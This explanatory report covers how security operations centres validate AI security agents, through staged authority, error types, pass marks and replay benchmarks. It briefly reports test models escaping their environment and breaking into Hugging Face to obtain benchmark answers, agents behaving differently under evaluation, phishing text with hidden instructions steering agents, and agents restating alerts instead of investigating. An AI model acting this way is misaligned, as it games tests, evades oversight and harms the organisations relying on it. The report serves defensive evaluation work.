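# Validating AI security agents before they act: parallel running, confidence scores and shift-handover summaries

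## What an AI security agent does and how its authority grows

An AI security agent uses a large language model to investigate signs of a cyberattack and then recommend a response or carry one out. It works for a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks, often in shifts around the clock. Some responses are drastic, such as cutting a computer off from the network or locking an employee out of an account. Before a team lets an agent take such steps without being asked, it needs evidence of how often the agent is right and how much harm its mistakes would do. Validation means gathering that evidence and expanding the agent's authority only as far as the evidence supports.

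SOCs turn to agents because they receive more warnings than their staff can read. Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, cite figures that put labour at 80% of a SOC's budget and the worldwide shortage of security staff at between 1.8 and 4 million. Much of the work is repetitive checking under pressure, and junior analysts burn out and leave.

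### One alert, from detection to recovery

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, somebody signs in to a finance employee's account at 07:50 on a Tuesday from a country that does not appear in the account's history. Twelve minutes later, the employee's laptop starts a program that no other machine in the company runs. The employee may be at a conference, setting up software for a video call, or a thief may have the password and be installing a remote-control tool.

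A log records the sign-in. A security information and event management platform (SIEM) gathers logs from across the network into one searchable store and runs detection rules on them. Here, one rule produces an alert for any successful login from a new country. The endpoint detection and response tool (EDR) separately records the program. This software runs on each laptop and server and records which programs start and what they connect to. It also lets the SOC isolate a machine remotely.

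Most alerts turn out to be harmless, though the proportion depends heavily on the rules that trigger them. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, describes how over-broad rules produce so many false alarms that tired analysts miss real incidents or get to them late. The agency calls this alert fatigue and considers it the more common problem. The guidance also covers the opposite mistake, rules so insensitive that they raise no alert during an attack. An agent that starts work from alerts cannot respond to those attacks, and a test made up only of alerts will not count them.

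A junior analyst, usually called Tier 1, triages the alert first, deciding whether to dismiss or escalate it. According to Habibzadeh and colleagues, the analyst judges whether the alert is valid and how severe it is, using information such as the importance of the machine and threat intelligence feeds (shared records of the addresses, files and methods that attackers use). The analyst might dismiss a login from a new country on its own, but escalates it when it appears together with the unknown program. A Tier 2 analyst then investigates whether the employee booked a trip, which program launched the unknown one, what address the unknown program contacts, and whether any other machine has contacted the same address.

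If the answers point to an attack, the SOC contains it by isolating the laptop, disabling the account and blocking the address. These actions stop the attack from spreading but don't repair the damage. During recovery, the team removes the attacker's tools, rebuilds the laptop, issues new credentials and restores the employee's access. Afterwards, it reviews which rules or procedures fell short. A case like this can easily last longer than one shift, so the outgoing analysts leave a handover summary of what is open, what they have done and what is still pending.

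### Where the agent enters

The earliest language-model tools in SOCs handled only text. An analyst could paste in an alert and get an explanation, but the model could not look anything up and sometimes made up missing information. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) traces how later systems became able to call tools. These systems run in a loop in which the model forms a plan, issues a query, takes in the result, revises the plan and queries again. Given the finance employee's alert, such an agent might pull three months of sign-ins from the SIEM, use the EDR to find the chain of programs that led to the unknown one, and compare the file with threat intelligence. It would then give a conclusion, a recommended response and perhaps a confidence score, which is a number for how likely the conclusion is to be right. An agent can therefore take over triage and much of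 the investigation, as well as containment if the team connects it to the right controls.

Vinay points out that the loop can entrench an early mistake, because a wrong hypothesis produces a poor query, whose misleading result then reinforces the hypothesis. In the example, the agent might assume that the employee is travelling, find last month's trip in the calendar and close the alert without querying the laptop. Some designs add a second agent to check the first, which helps, though an error that one agent makes and another approves can spread quickly. Other designs confine the agent to a fixed list of tool calls in prescribed formats. An agent without a call for changing firewall rules cannot change them, but it can still misread the evidence and send a correctly formatted request to isolate the wrong machine. Such restrictions limit the damage an agent can do, but they do not test its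 judgement.

SOCs also use an older kind of automation, the security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, which carries out playbooks of response steps that people have written in advance. A playbook for the example might isolate the laptop and notify the duty analyst if a login from a new country and a never-seen program involve the same employee within thirty minutes. Anyone who reads that rule can tell what it will do, including that it will isolate the laptop of an employee who logs in from a conference abroad and installs a video-call program minutes later. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its SOAR guidance that a badly configured platform can mistake regular behaviour for an attack and disrupt the service it protects.

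Teams want an agent because it could find the conference booking and hold back, but nobody can list all the paths it might take beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that six government agencies issued in May 2026, warns that agents may act differently even on prompts that look identical. A single correct run therefore proves much less about an agent than about a playbook, and validation has to measure how often the agent acts correctly over many cases. Attackers also write some of the text that the agent reads. The agencies give the example of a phishing email with hidden instructions that induce an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A playbook that only matches fixed conditions can't be given instructions this way. A team can combine the two by having the agent choose among playbooks and the SOAR platform execute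 the chosen one, which at least makes the list of possible actions finite.

### The stages of authority

A SOC can widen an agent's authority in four stages. The last column gives the terms that official advice uses for the human role.

| Stage | What the agent works on | Who decides on the response | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tests | Stored data from past or staged attacks and from harmless activity | Nobody; the events are over | No term applies |
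| Parallel running (shadow mode) | Live alerts | Analysts, independently of the agent, whose output changes nothing | No term applies |
| Advisory use | Live alerts | A person, who considers the agent's recommendation | In the loop |
| Operational use within limits | Live alerts that call for an authorised kind of action | The agent, without approval in each case | On the loop, or out of it |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines the terms in the last column in its interim advice, which Turner summarises in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. With a human in the loop, people approve actions before they occur. With a human on the loop, people monitor the activity and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system runs without human review. All three terms describe a person's role when an agent acts, so they do not apply to the first two stages,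 in which the agent cannot act. Most of the evidence has to come from those two stages.

Recorded tests are safe and repeatable, and reviewers already know the right answers. But they include only attacks that somebody managed to record, and the six agencies add that agents may change their behaviour while under evaluation. Parallel running avoids some of these problems because the alerts are real and nobody yet knows what they mean. It carries some risk because the agent needs to read live and often sensitive data, but a wrong conclusion harms no one. Parallel running cannot show how analysts behave once they see the agent's recommendations, so that question has to wait for advisory use.

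A security team gives an agent authority separately for each action class, a group of response actions of similar risk. The same agent might be allowed to block outside addresses by itself but only to recommend disabling accounts. Closing an alert is also an action, though a team may not think of it as one because it seems so mild. If the agent closes alerts that no analyst looks at again, it is already in operational use for that class, whatever the team calls the arrangement.

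"On the loop" can also sound safer than it is. The six agencies observe that AI agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Monitoring is a reasonable safeguard for isolating laptops, because a supervisor who notices a mistake after ten minutes can reconnect the machine, but it is a poor safeguard for deleting records, which may not be recoverable.

### Three kinds of error

The agent can mishandle the finance employee's alert in three ways, and their consequences differ so much that a team has to count them separately.

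If a thief made the login and the agent dismisses it, the agent has missed an attack. Overall accuracy barely reflects this error. If 10 alerts in 1,000 are real attacks, a system that dismisses every alert is right about the other 990, so its accuracy is 99%. Its miss rate, the share of real attacks it dismisses, is 100%.

If the employee really was at a conference, the activity was harmless, and isolating the laptop and disabling the account makes them lose a morning's work. The same error across many accounts can stop an organisation working, as customers of Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, found in April 2025. Administrators at various organisations reported mass lockouts, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, and many suspected false alarms because the passwords on the affected accounts were unique and unused. Microsoft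 later confirmed, according to the security company SOCRadar, that it had mistakenly logged some short-lived sign-in tokens, and that invalidating them generated alerts and locked out a small percentage of users over five hours on 20 April. No AI agent was involved, and the lockouts followed automatically from a false alarm that many accounts shared. An agent with the same authority and a recurring misjudgement could cause the same problem.

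The remaining error is a correct response that comes too late. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), published by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes such a case at Capita, a British outsourcing company. On 22 March 2023 an employee's device downloaded a malicious file. A high-priority alert followed within ten minutes, along with some immediate automated action. Capita aimed to respond within one hour but took 58 hours to quarantine the device. By then the attacker had exploited its systems. Over the following days the attacker copied nearly a terabyte of data, including the personal information of 6.6 million people, and deployed ransomware. A summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray reports the regulator's view that isolating the device within four hours would probably have prevented the later stages of the attack. It adds that Capita's security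 operations centre (SOC) often had a single analyst on shift.

Capita's alert would count as a success if judged only on whether the verdict was right. Detection worked, the alert had high priority, and the SOC eventually took the right action. Validation therefore needs to measure response time as well as accuracy, and the time available may be short. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. CrowdStrike sells security products and has an interest in making threats seem urgent, and the Capita case suggests that responding within a few hours can sometimes be enough. Still, on CrowdStrike's figures, even Capita's one-hour target would often have been too slow.

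Requiring human approval for each containment action, the usual remedy for the other two errors, should reduce wrongful lockouts, but it also delays every response. The wait may be long at three in the morning with one analyst on shift. A team that counts only wrong actions will always find that more approval is safer, because its count leaves out the harm caused by delay.

### What official advice asks for

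Three pieces of government advice from 2026 are relevant to how fast an agent's authority should grow. The joint guidance from May has the widest backing, from the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK. These agencies address organisations that use agents for any purpose, not SOCs in particular. They recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and evaluating it continuously to determine when to expand its scope and when to roll it back. They also recommend that people, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, and that people classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

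A workable reading of the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is that agents start with low-risk tasks and that high-impact actions still need human approval. The agencies say in one sentence that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out containment actions such as disabling a finance employee's account. But elsewhere in the document they propose approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well for high stakes, so they evidently expect some agents to go beyond low-risk tasks.

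On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice prompted by a test at OpenAI. Models with their usual safeguards switched off had exploited an unknown software flaw, got out of the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the solutions to the benchmark they were being tested on. The agency concluded that agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders, and it encourages organisations to adopt them. It advises organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature, and to require human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

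The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August, Infosecurity Magazine reports, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice is to work out first how much autonomy, if any, an agent needs. The centre also wants organisations to name people responsible for what an agent does, regularly reassess whether its autonomy still fits their tolerance for risk, and be able to halt it immediately. Turner says halting an agent may involve cutting its network access and its connection to the underlying model, since stopping the program alone may not be enough. The centre suggests running experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible but inconvenient for a SOC, which has the fewest staff on nights and weekends and stands to gain most from an agent then.

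All of this advice favours gradual deployment, but none of it gives a numerical test for moving up a stage. The joint guidance sets no maximum miss rate, minimum number of cases or length of trial. The July notice ties autonomy to "confidence" without giving a way to measure it. Neither Turner nor Infosecurity Magazine reports a pass mark in the NCSC's interim advice. Turner describes a four-level scale for network restrictions, from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model, but it measures how tightly an organisation has restricted an agent, not how well the agent performs.

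The omission is defensible because a hospital and a web shop could hardly share one threshold, and the six agencies concede that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to minor changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. But a SOC could follow every recommendation and still give its agent more authority based only on a good impression. The team therefore has to set its own thresholds before the results come in. It also needs different thresholds for different actions, so it must first rate how risky each action is. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC outlined a method for this in September.

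## Sorting response actions by risk and setting pass marks

Before rating an agent's actions, a team has to list everything the agent is able to do, which is often more than anyone intends. A team might connect the agent to the EDR just to look up programs on laptops, but the same connection may let it isolate any machine the EDR covers, including the server that takes customers' payments. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the software company Dariel, tells IT-Online that an agent will probably obey a prompt forbidding it to disable privileged accounts without approval. Where the rule matters, Slankamenac would build the approval step into the permission itself. If an agent should never delete infrastructure, the account it runs under shouldn't have permission to delete it.

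The remaining actions have to be grouped by target as well as by command. Isolating a laptop and isolating a payment server may take the same click in the EDR, but they belong in different action classes. To tell the two machines apart, the software that carries out the agent's requests needs an accurate inventory with a named owner for each system. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that AI cannot make up for poor visibility of an organisation's machines or unclear ownership of its risks.

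The team then asks four questions about each action:

- Can someone undo it, and how fast? The clock should run until people are working normally again, so it includes the time before anyone notices the mistake.
- How many people and systems does it touch? An account that belongs to one person may also run the overnight backup.
- What does a wrongful use cost? It may be one employee's morning or a day without sales.
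- What does an hour's delay cost in a real attack? In the Capita breach, isolating one device within four hours would probably have prevented the later stages.

The first three questions cover reasons for caution, and the last covers a reason for speed. The harm that a wrong action or a delay could cause also helps determine how confident the agent must be before it acts.

### The NCSC's framework

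In the NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* (21 September 2026), Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, sets out a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, lists its criteria as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A practitioner quoted in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders* lists potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability, which appear to be the same criteria in other words.

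Isolating the finance employee's laptop might be rated as follows. Reach is narrow because isolation affects one machine. Impact on that machine is severe because it loses all network access. Criticality is modest on most days but high on the day the employee runs the payroll. The SOC has isolated many laptops before, so predictability is good, and reversal is easy.

Predictability is a useful addition to the four questions, because a team that doesn't know what an action will do can misjudge the other answers. The framework's five criteria, as Martin lists them, help a team judge how much harm an agent could do by acting, but none covers the harm of waiting, so the team still needs the question about delay.

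Chismon's wider claim is that the obstacles to automated defence are largely organisational. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works or the malware calls home. Defensive work often has no such signal, and it is done on live systems that the business depends on. In Chismon's hypothetical examples, a patch takes down the VPN (the encrypted connection that remote staff use) or a firewall rule breaks a business function. Martin reports Chismon's conclusion that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that some boards would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that knocks out the company's systems, except that after the botched defence they could call someone to complain.

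Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs agrees that the problem is governance, but thinks organisations can remove much of the friction. In Global Security Mag, he proposes that they approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with clear ownership of each system, fixed checks and a tested way to undo the change. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still need human approval. Slankamenac also objects to requiring a person to approve every step, because an organisation can automate the whole investigation and still have to wait for one person before it responds.

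Chismon and Krell disagree about whether a person signs off on each laptop the agent isolates, as Chismon holds, or on the decision to let the agent isolate laptops, and is accountable for what they sign. Only Krell's arrangement, the second, is compatible with operational use. It seems defensible where the class of actions is narrow enough for the person signing to foresee the worst case, and hard to defend elsewhere.

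### Proving that a low-risk action is low-risk

Krell's proposal depends on the team correctly identifying low-risk actions. According to ITPro, the lowest-risk actions in the NCSC's scheme are often those that advise a human without affecting systems. For actions that do affect systems, Chismon says more research is needed on how to prove deterministically that "low-risk" ones really are low-risk. Such a proof would rule out at least a specified kind of harm, while a trial can show only that an action did no harm in the cases tried.

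One of Chismon's examples is whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect. The team could then close all the other routes without cutting anyone off. But logs record only past connections, so a program that connects once a year to file the accounts may not appear in six months of traffic. His other example would address that gap by having AI examine a system and its compiled programs to establish exactly which network calls it could ever make. Chismon calls the main obstacles organisational, but this one is technical. An organisation may have good reason to withhold consent if nobody can yet prove that closing the routes is safe. The NCSC has since added an AI chapter to its research problem book.

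In April 2025, a protective step at Microsoft locked legitimate Entra ID users out of their accounts. Microsoft had invalidated some sign-in tokens, which looks like a mild precaution, but the harm was hard to predict because it came from an automatic reaction to that step. No AI agent was involved, but the case points to two checks for any action class: what other automation the action might set off, and how many times the agent could repeat it before someone steps in. Locking one account by mistake is a nuisance, but locking 400 in an hour can stop a company, so a limit on actions per hour is a simple safeguard.

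Until better proofs exist, a team can support its judgement that an action is "low-risk" but cannot prove it. It can rehearse the action on spare machines, time the reversal, and ask each system's owner what depends on that system. The NCSC also recommends incident plans that cover failures of the agent itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

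### Five actions compared

A mid-sized company might sort five common actions as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and a hospital or a bank would choose others.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Evidence required | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding context to a ticket | Yes, by editing the ticket, though an analyst may already have relied on it | One case | At most 2 notes in 200 contain a serious error when reviewers compare them with the logs | SOC manager, once for the class |
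| Dismissing an alert | Yes, but only if somebody looks again | One alert if it is harmless, possibly the whole network if it is not | No missed attack among 150 real ones; continuing rechecks of a random sample | Head of security, once for the class |
| Isolating a laptop | Yes, within minutes of somebody noticing | One employee | At most 2 wrongful isolations in 100; a rehearsed reconnection; an hourly limit | Heads of security and IT, once for the class |
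| Disabling an administrator's account | Yes, if another administrator can still sign in; interrupted jobs take longer | Every system the account manages | Tested recommendations and a working emergency account; the agent does not act alone | Duty manager, in each case |
| Isolating a payment or industrial control server | The connection, yes; lost sales or a halted process, no | All customers, or a physical process | A rehearsal with the engineers who run the server; the agent does not act alone | The service's owner or a deputy on call, in each case |

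Isolating a laptop is the least controversial action in the table. Slankamenac puts isolating a single endpoint among the actions that can run with little or no approval. Speed also matters here, because an intruder can use a stolen laptop session to reach other machines within the hour.

An administrator's account is a harder case because both kinds of mistake can do serious harm. A thief who controls it can create new accounts, switch off security tools and reach most of the network, so delay is far more dangerous than with an ordinary account. But a wrongful lockout may remove the person who would fix it. An attacker could even try to cause one by planting signs of compromise on every administrator's account so that the agent shuts the defenders out. Slankamenac warns that attackers will create or alter emails, logs and tickets to push an agent towards a particular action. One option less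 drastic than a lockout is to end the account's current sessions and require a fresh sign-in with a second factor, which interrupts many thieves and delays a genuine administrator by a minute or two. The team can give that action its own class, test it separately, and leave full disablement to a person.

The literature gives arguments both for and against automatically isolating industrial control servers. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper, argues that energy systems and similar networks need automated detection and containment to stay available during an attack, but also that even seconds of disruption there can cause outages, safety hazards and financial loss. A mistaken containment could cause the same harm as an attack, and Ferguson makes the same point about industrial, medical and public-sector systems in Professional Security. Requiring a person to approve each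 isolation is slow, so it only makes sense if someone with the authority to decide can be reached at any hour. It would also be worth agreeing beforehand on less disruptive steps, such as cutting the link between the office network and the plant while the plant keeps running, though only the plant's engineers can say whether that would in fact be less disruptive.

### Why dismissing an alert can be the most dangerous action

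Dismissing an alert would score as low risk on almost all of the NCSC's criteria, because it changes no system, interrupts nobody's work, and takes one click to reverse. Although it resembles the advisory tasks that the centre considers safest, such as adding context to a ticket, it takes the case away from a person instead of giving them information.

Wrong isolations are easier to discover than wrong dismissals. If the agent wrongly isolates the finance employee's laptop, the employee rings the help desk and the SOC learns of the error that morning. If the agent wrongly dismisses the alert, the employee doesn't know that anything happened, so nobody reports it. The handover summary also omits the case, so the next shift never hears of it. A team that measures errors by counting complaints couldn't tell a perfect agent from one that dismissed every attack until a visible attack, such as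 ransomware, occurred.

Slankamenac treats this work as routine and lets the agent close "obvious false positives" with the reason recorded. That is a reasonable start, but the agent decides what is obvious, and a recorded reason only helps if somebody reads it. A team could define "obvious" more precisely by letting the agent close only exact repeats of alerts that analysts have already ruled harmless, with the same rule, machine and program, and leaving anything new to a person. An attacker may still hide behind a familiar pattern, so analysts should recheck a random sample of closed alerts without knowing what the agent concluded, and any later alert on the same account should reopen the earlier one.

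Dismissing alerts also needs a different kind of pass mark. Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept one or two percent of an agent's immediate actions being false positives that someone reverses by hand. That tolerance is workable for isolating laptops, where it means one or two inconvenienced employees per hundred isolations, but not for dismissals. If 1% of alerts are real attacks, an agent that dismisses every alert would be wrong only 1% of the time, which meets the tolerance, yet it would miss every attack. The pass mark for dismissals therefore has to be a share of real attacks, with that denominator written down.

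### Fixing the pass marks before the test

DIGIT reports the NCSC's advice that organisations determine how much autonomy an agent needs, and how much risk they will accept, before choosing controls. Similarly, it makes sense to set the pass mark before testing an agent. Suppose an agent misses 3 of 60 recorded attacks. A team without a pass mark can call 95% detection excellent. If the agent had missed 6, the team could have said that 90% is probably better than a tired analyst manages on a night shift. A test is evidence only if a bad agent would be likely to fail it, and every agent can pass if the team changes the mark to fit the result. By the time the results arrive, the team may also have paid for the product and promised it to management, which adds pressure to pass it.

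Teams more often pick the most flattering of several results than invent a pass mark after the fact. For example, they may leave out a difficult type of attack or report only the best month. Suppose a poor agent has a 10% chance of looking good on any single measure. If the team can choose among ten independent measures, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but the agent is still much more likely to pass than if the team had chosen one measure in advance.

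A usable pass mark therefore needs one main measure for each action class, the worst acceptable result, the number of cases, and the date or count at which the trial ends. The number of cases matters because an agent can easily pass a small test by luck. An agent that misses one attack in ten on average has a 35% chance of catching every attack in a test of ten. With the 150 attacks in the table, even an agent that misses one in fifty has only about a 5% chance of catching them all, assuming the attacks are independent.

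The team also has to agree on what counts as a correct answer, because defensive work often lacks a clear measure of success. Suppose the agent isolates a laptop that a hired tester is using to stage an attack, or one on which an employee has installed forbidden but harmless software. In both cases, some reviewers will call the isolation a success and others a false alarm. Deciding such cases before the test takes an afternoon. Once the results are in, a single ruling can determine whether the agent passes, and knowing this may sway the reviewers.

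A team may not know what pass mark is sensible until it has seen an agent work, so it can run a small pilot and look at the analysts' own record on similar alerts before setting the marks. Sometimes the main trial will still show that a mark was wrong, for instance because half the "missed attacks" turn out to be harmless activity that somebody mislabelled. The team may then change the mark, provided that it records the old mark, the new mark and the reason, gets the change signed by whoever signs for the action class, and retests the agent on cases that played no part in the decision.

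## Testing the agent on recorded attacks

A pass mark such as "no missed attack among 150 real ones" requires 150 attacks with known outcomes, and the quickest way to find them is to look through past incidents. In a replay test, the team loads the logs from an old incident into a separate copy of its SIEM and gives the agent the alert that opened the case. The agent then investigates as if the alert had just arrived, without being told how the case ended.

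Picking out the relevant log lines is much of the investigation, so pasting them into a prompt with the alert and asking for a verdict would leave that part untested, though it would be much less work. With the finance employee's login, the hard part is thinking to check the laptop. Almost any analyst would escalate after seeing the foreign sign-in and the unknown program side by side.

### Building a replay

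*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test of this kind built from public recordings of a staged attack on a company network. A SOC can follow much the same steps with its own records.

The team first chooses incidents, both attacks and harmless activity, in roughly their real proportions. Its own archive wrongly marks attacks that everybody missed as harmless, a gap that staged attacks can partly fill. For *SIR-Bench* (2026), Begimher, Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services re-enacted 129 patterns from the company's incident records in fresh cloud accounts, producing 794 cases with genuine logs and no customer data. Where the original case had been a false alarm, they carried out a real attack in the same surroundings, so that the agent can't identify an attack from the surroundings alone.

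Somebody also has to establish the right answer for each case. At Amazon, one engineer labelled each case and a second reviewed it, and they disagreed on about 8% of cases. A SOC should expect at least as much disagreement about its own incidents, which are messier. It can have a senior reviewer rule later on what each disputed alert was (adjudication), or leave those cases out.

Next, the team hides the outcomes. ALERT-BENCH keeps its labels outside anything the agent can query. In a working SOC, the outcome can also leak from places such as the ticket's closing note, a field showing that someone later disabled the account, or a threat intelligence feed that has since listed the attacker's address. The team has to restore all of these to their state at the time of the alert. Later logs can also reveal the outcome. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis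 and Grov, 2026) used a simple window from 25 minutes before the alert to five minutes after it. It compared a period with an attack and one without, and 100 runs cost less than $10 per model, so a first test can be inexpensive.

The surrounding logs then go back into the SIEM, including the irrelevant ones. Tsegai and colleagues fed theirs in time order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised the alerts again and kept the original times and machine names. If some logs have expired, the agent's score will partly reflect the missing logs. Amazon's agent had only the cloud platform's activity log, which doesn't record what programs do inside a machine, and it recognised 47.8% of the false alarms about malicious files.

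A team sharing its replay with a supplier also has to protect the identities of the people in the logs. Replacing each name with a consistent code preserves the connections an investigator needs, but *From Production SIEM to Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts* (2026) warns that those connections can also help an outsider identify people. It recommends measuring that risk instead of assuming that the codes remove it.

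The agent should have the same searches it will have on live alerts, with any containment control replaced by a dummy that records the request. ALERT-BENCH offers four kinds of search and a list of machines. The testing team should also keep the model version, instructions and number of searches allowed fixed, and run each case several times. Begimher and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs.

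Finally, the team scores the decision and the investigation separately. It scores the decision by the miss rate and the share of harmless alerts that the agent escalated. To score the investigation, reviewers list in advance what a thorough analyst would find beyond the alert itself, then count how much of it the agent found. This exposes agents that restate the alert as if they had investigated it, which Begimher and colleagues call alert parroting. Their agent detected 97.1% of attacks, more than the 85–90% they estimate for Tier 2 analysts under time pressure, and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. But it found only 41.9% of the facts that required investigation. Even the 41.9% figure looks too high, because none of the four attack types scored above it and their weighted average is about a third. An agent that detects the attack but finds only a third of these facts might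 be good enough for triage, but its findings are a poor basis for deciding which machines to isolate.

### Five approaches, one model

The ALERT-BENCH sample has 1,247 alerts from four days of activity, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning on all of them, using the same model and searches. The table shows how many attack alerts each approach dismissed. The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine were calculated from other figures in the paper.

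| Approach | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 115 | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 | 54.2% |
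| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 | 70.2% |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks. It also used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models process), at about 5,000 per alert compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification. Most of the misses were avoidable in principle, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one approach and only 26 were missed by all five.

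So many attacks may have got through because the agents' searches found no records. A ReAct agent dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches all returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records, and the fifth, Direct-Prompt, dismissed 80%.

An empty search can be good evidence, but only about what the agent searched for. Suppose the agent looks up the finance employee's laptop by name in a log that lists machines by network address. The search would find nothing whether or not a thief was using the laptop, so the agent would be wrong to close the alert because "no suspicious activity was found".

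In ALERT-BENCH, searches that returned no records were little help in deciding which alerts to dismiss. The five approaches made 1,148 dismissals after such searches, and 937 of them (82%) were correct. Harmless alerts also made up 82% of the whole sample, so random dismissals would have been about as accurate. Because most alerts are harmless, dismissing them after an empty search looks successful day to day, and the harm comes almost entirely from missed attacks.

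This is a correlation, and some attacks may have been both hard to search for and hard to judge. But a team can test the explanation with little effort by taking alerts that its agent dismissed after searches that returned nothing, having an analyst write better searches, and checking whether the agent changes its verdict.

The agents also investigated no harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. The number of searches differed by at most 25% between the two decisions, and four of the five approaches retrieved fewer useful results before a dismissal. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating. Agents should investigate more before a dismissal, because people rarely recheck dismissed alerts. A team could, for example, require the agent to retrieve the recent activity of both the account and the machine before closing an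 alert.

### How much the miss rate proves

Most of this would not be visible from accuracy alone. Direct-Prompt was about 93% accurate even though it missed two in five attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification was 81.8% accurate, slightly below the 82% that an agent would score by dismissing all 1,247 alerts.

The miss rates are also limited because the sample tests a narrow skill. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules that respond when a web server returns errors, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. The attacker was scanning a website by requesting hundreds of pages that might or might not exist. A playbook of escalating every alert from these two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. AIDA, a more elaborate system that Tsegai and colleagues built, missed 3.1%. The playbook would still be a poor choice for a real website,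 where broken links and badly written software set off the same rules all day.

The 220 scanning alerts came from two bouts of scanning, not 220 separate attacks. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from one type of scan and 47 of the 94 from the other. A SOC that received those 133 escalations about one website would know that somebody was scanning it, even though the agent had closed the other 87 alerts. Counted by incident, the agent caught both scans. The later and more dangerous step, when the attacker gained administrator rights on a machine, produced only two alerts in the sample, which is too few to draw any conclusion. A team should therefore count incidents as well as alerts, and make sure that each stage of an attack appears in many separate incidents.

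The harmless alerts were mostly routine as well. Successful email logins accounted for 433 of them, and notices about encrypted connections for another 273. Few were likely to make an agent raise a false alarm the way a conference trip might.

All five approaches ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and which is now several generations behind the strongest models. A team choosing an agent today would have to rerun the test with a newer model to learn whether it also misses 40% of attacks and trusts empty search results.

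### When the test supplies the evidence

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results on the SIABench benchmark. It has 135 triage cases, of which 55 are attacks and 80 are false alarms. In each case the agent gets an alert and a packet capture (a recording of network traffic) cut down to about 10,000 packets. It can examine the recording with the usual command-line tools and must say whether the alert is real.

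GPT-5 was right in 98% of the 100 cases from one public dataset and 97.1% of the 35 from another. It missed three of the 55 attacks and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four models in this part, scored 75% and 51.4%. Most of its errors were harmless traffic flagged as attacks.

GPT-5's miss rate in SIABench (three in 55) is much lower than the one in ALERT-BENCH (91 in 225), but the two tests used different models, attacks and tasks, so the difference doesn't show that newer models have solved triage. In SIABench the agent is given the right ten thousand packets, so it can't miss an attack by searching the wrong log, as it can in ALERT-BENCH. Neither paper tests the same model on the same alerts with and without the search, so the papers don't show how much of the difference comes from searching.

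A SOC can measure this for its own agent by running each incident twice, once with the relevant logs attached and once with only the alert. An agent that fails only the second run needs better searches or a better guide to where things are logged. If it fails both, its judgement is the problem, and more data won't help.

SIABench also includes 25 deeper investigations with 229 questions, covering memory dumps, malicious files and phishing emails. Newer models do much better on these than older ones. On average, GPT-4o answered 58% of the questions in a case correctly, compared with 81% for GPT-5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every question right in only 8 of the 25 cases, the most of any model, and GPT-5 in 5. Models often got later questions wrong because of an earlier mistake. For instance, a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF couldn't then analyse it.

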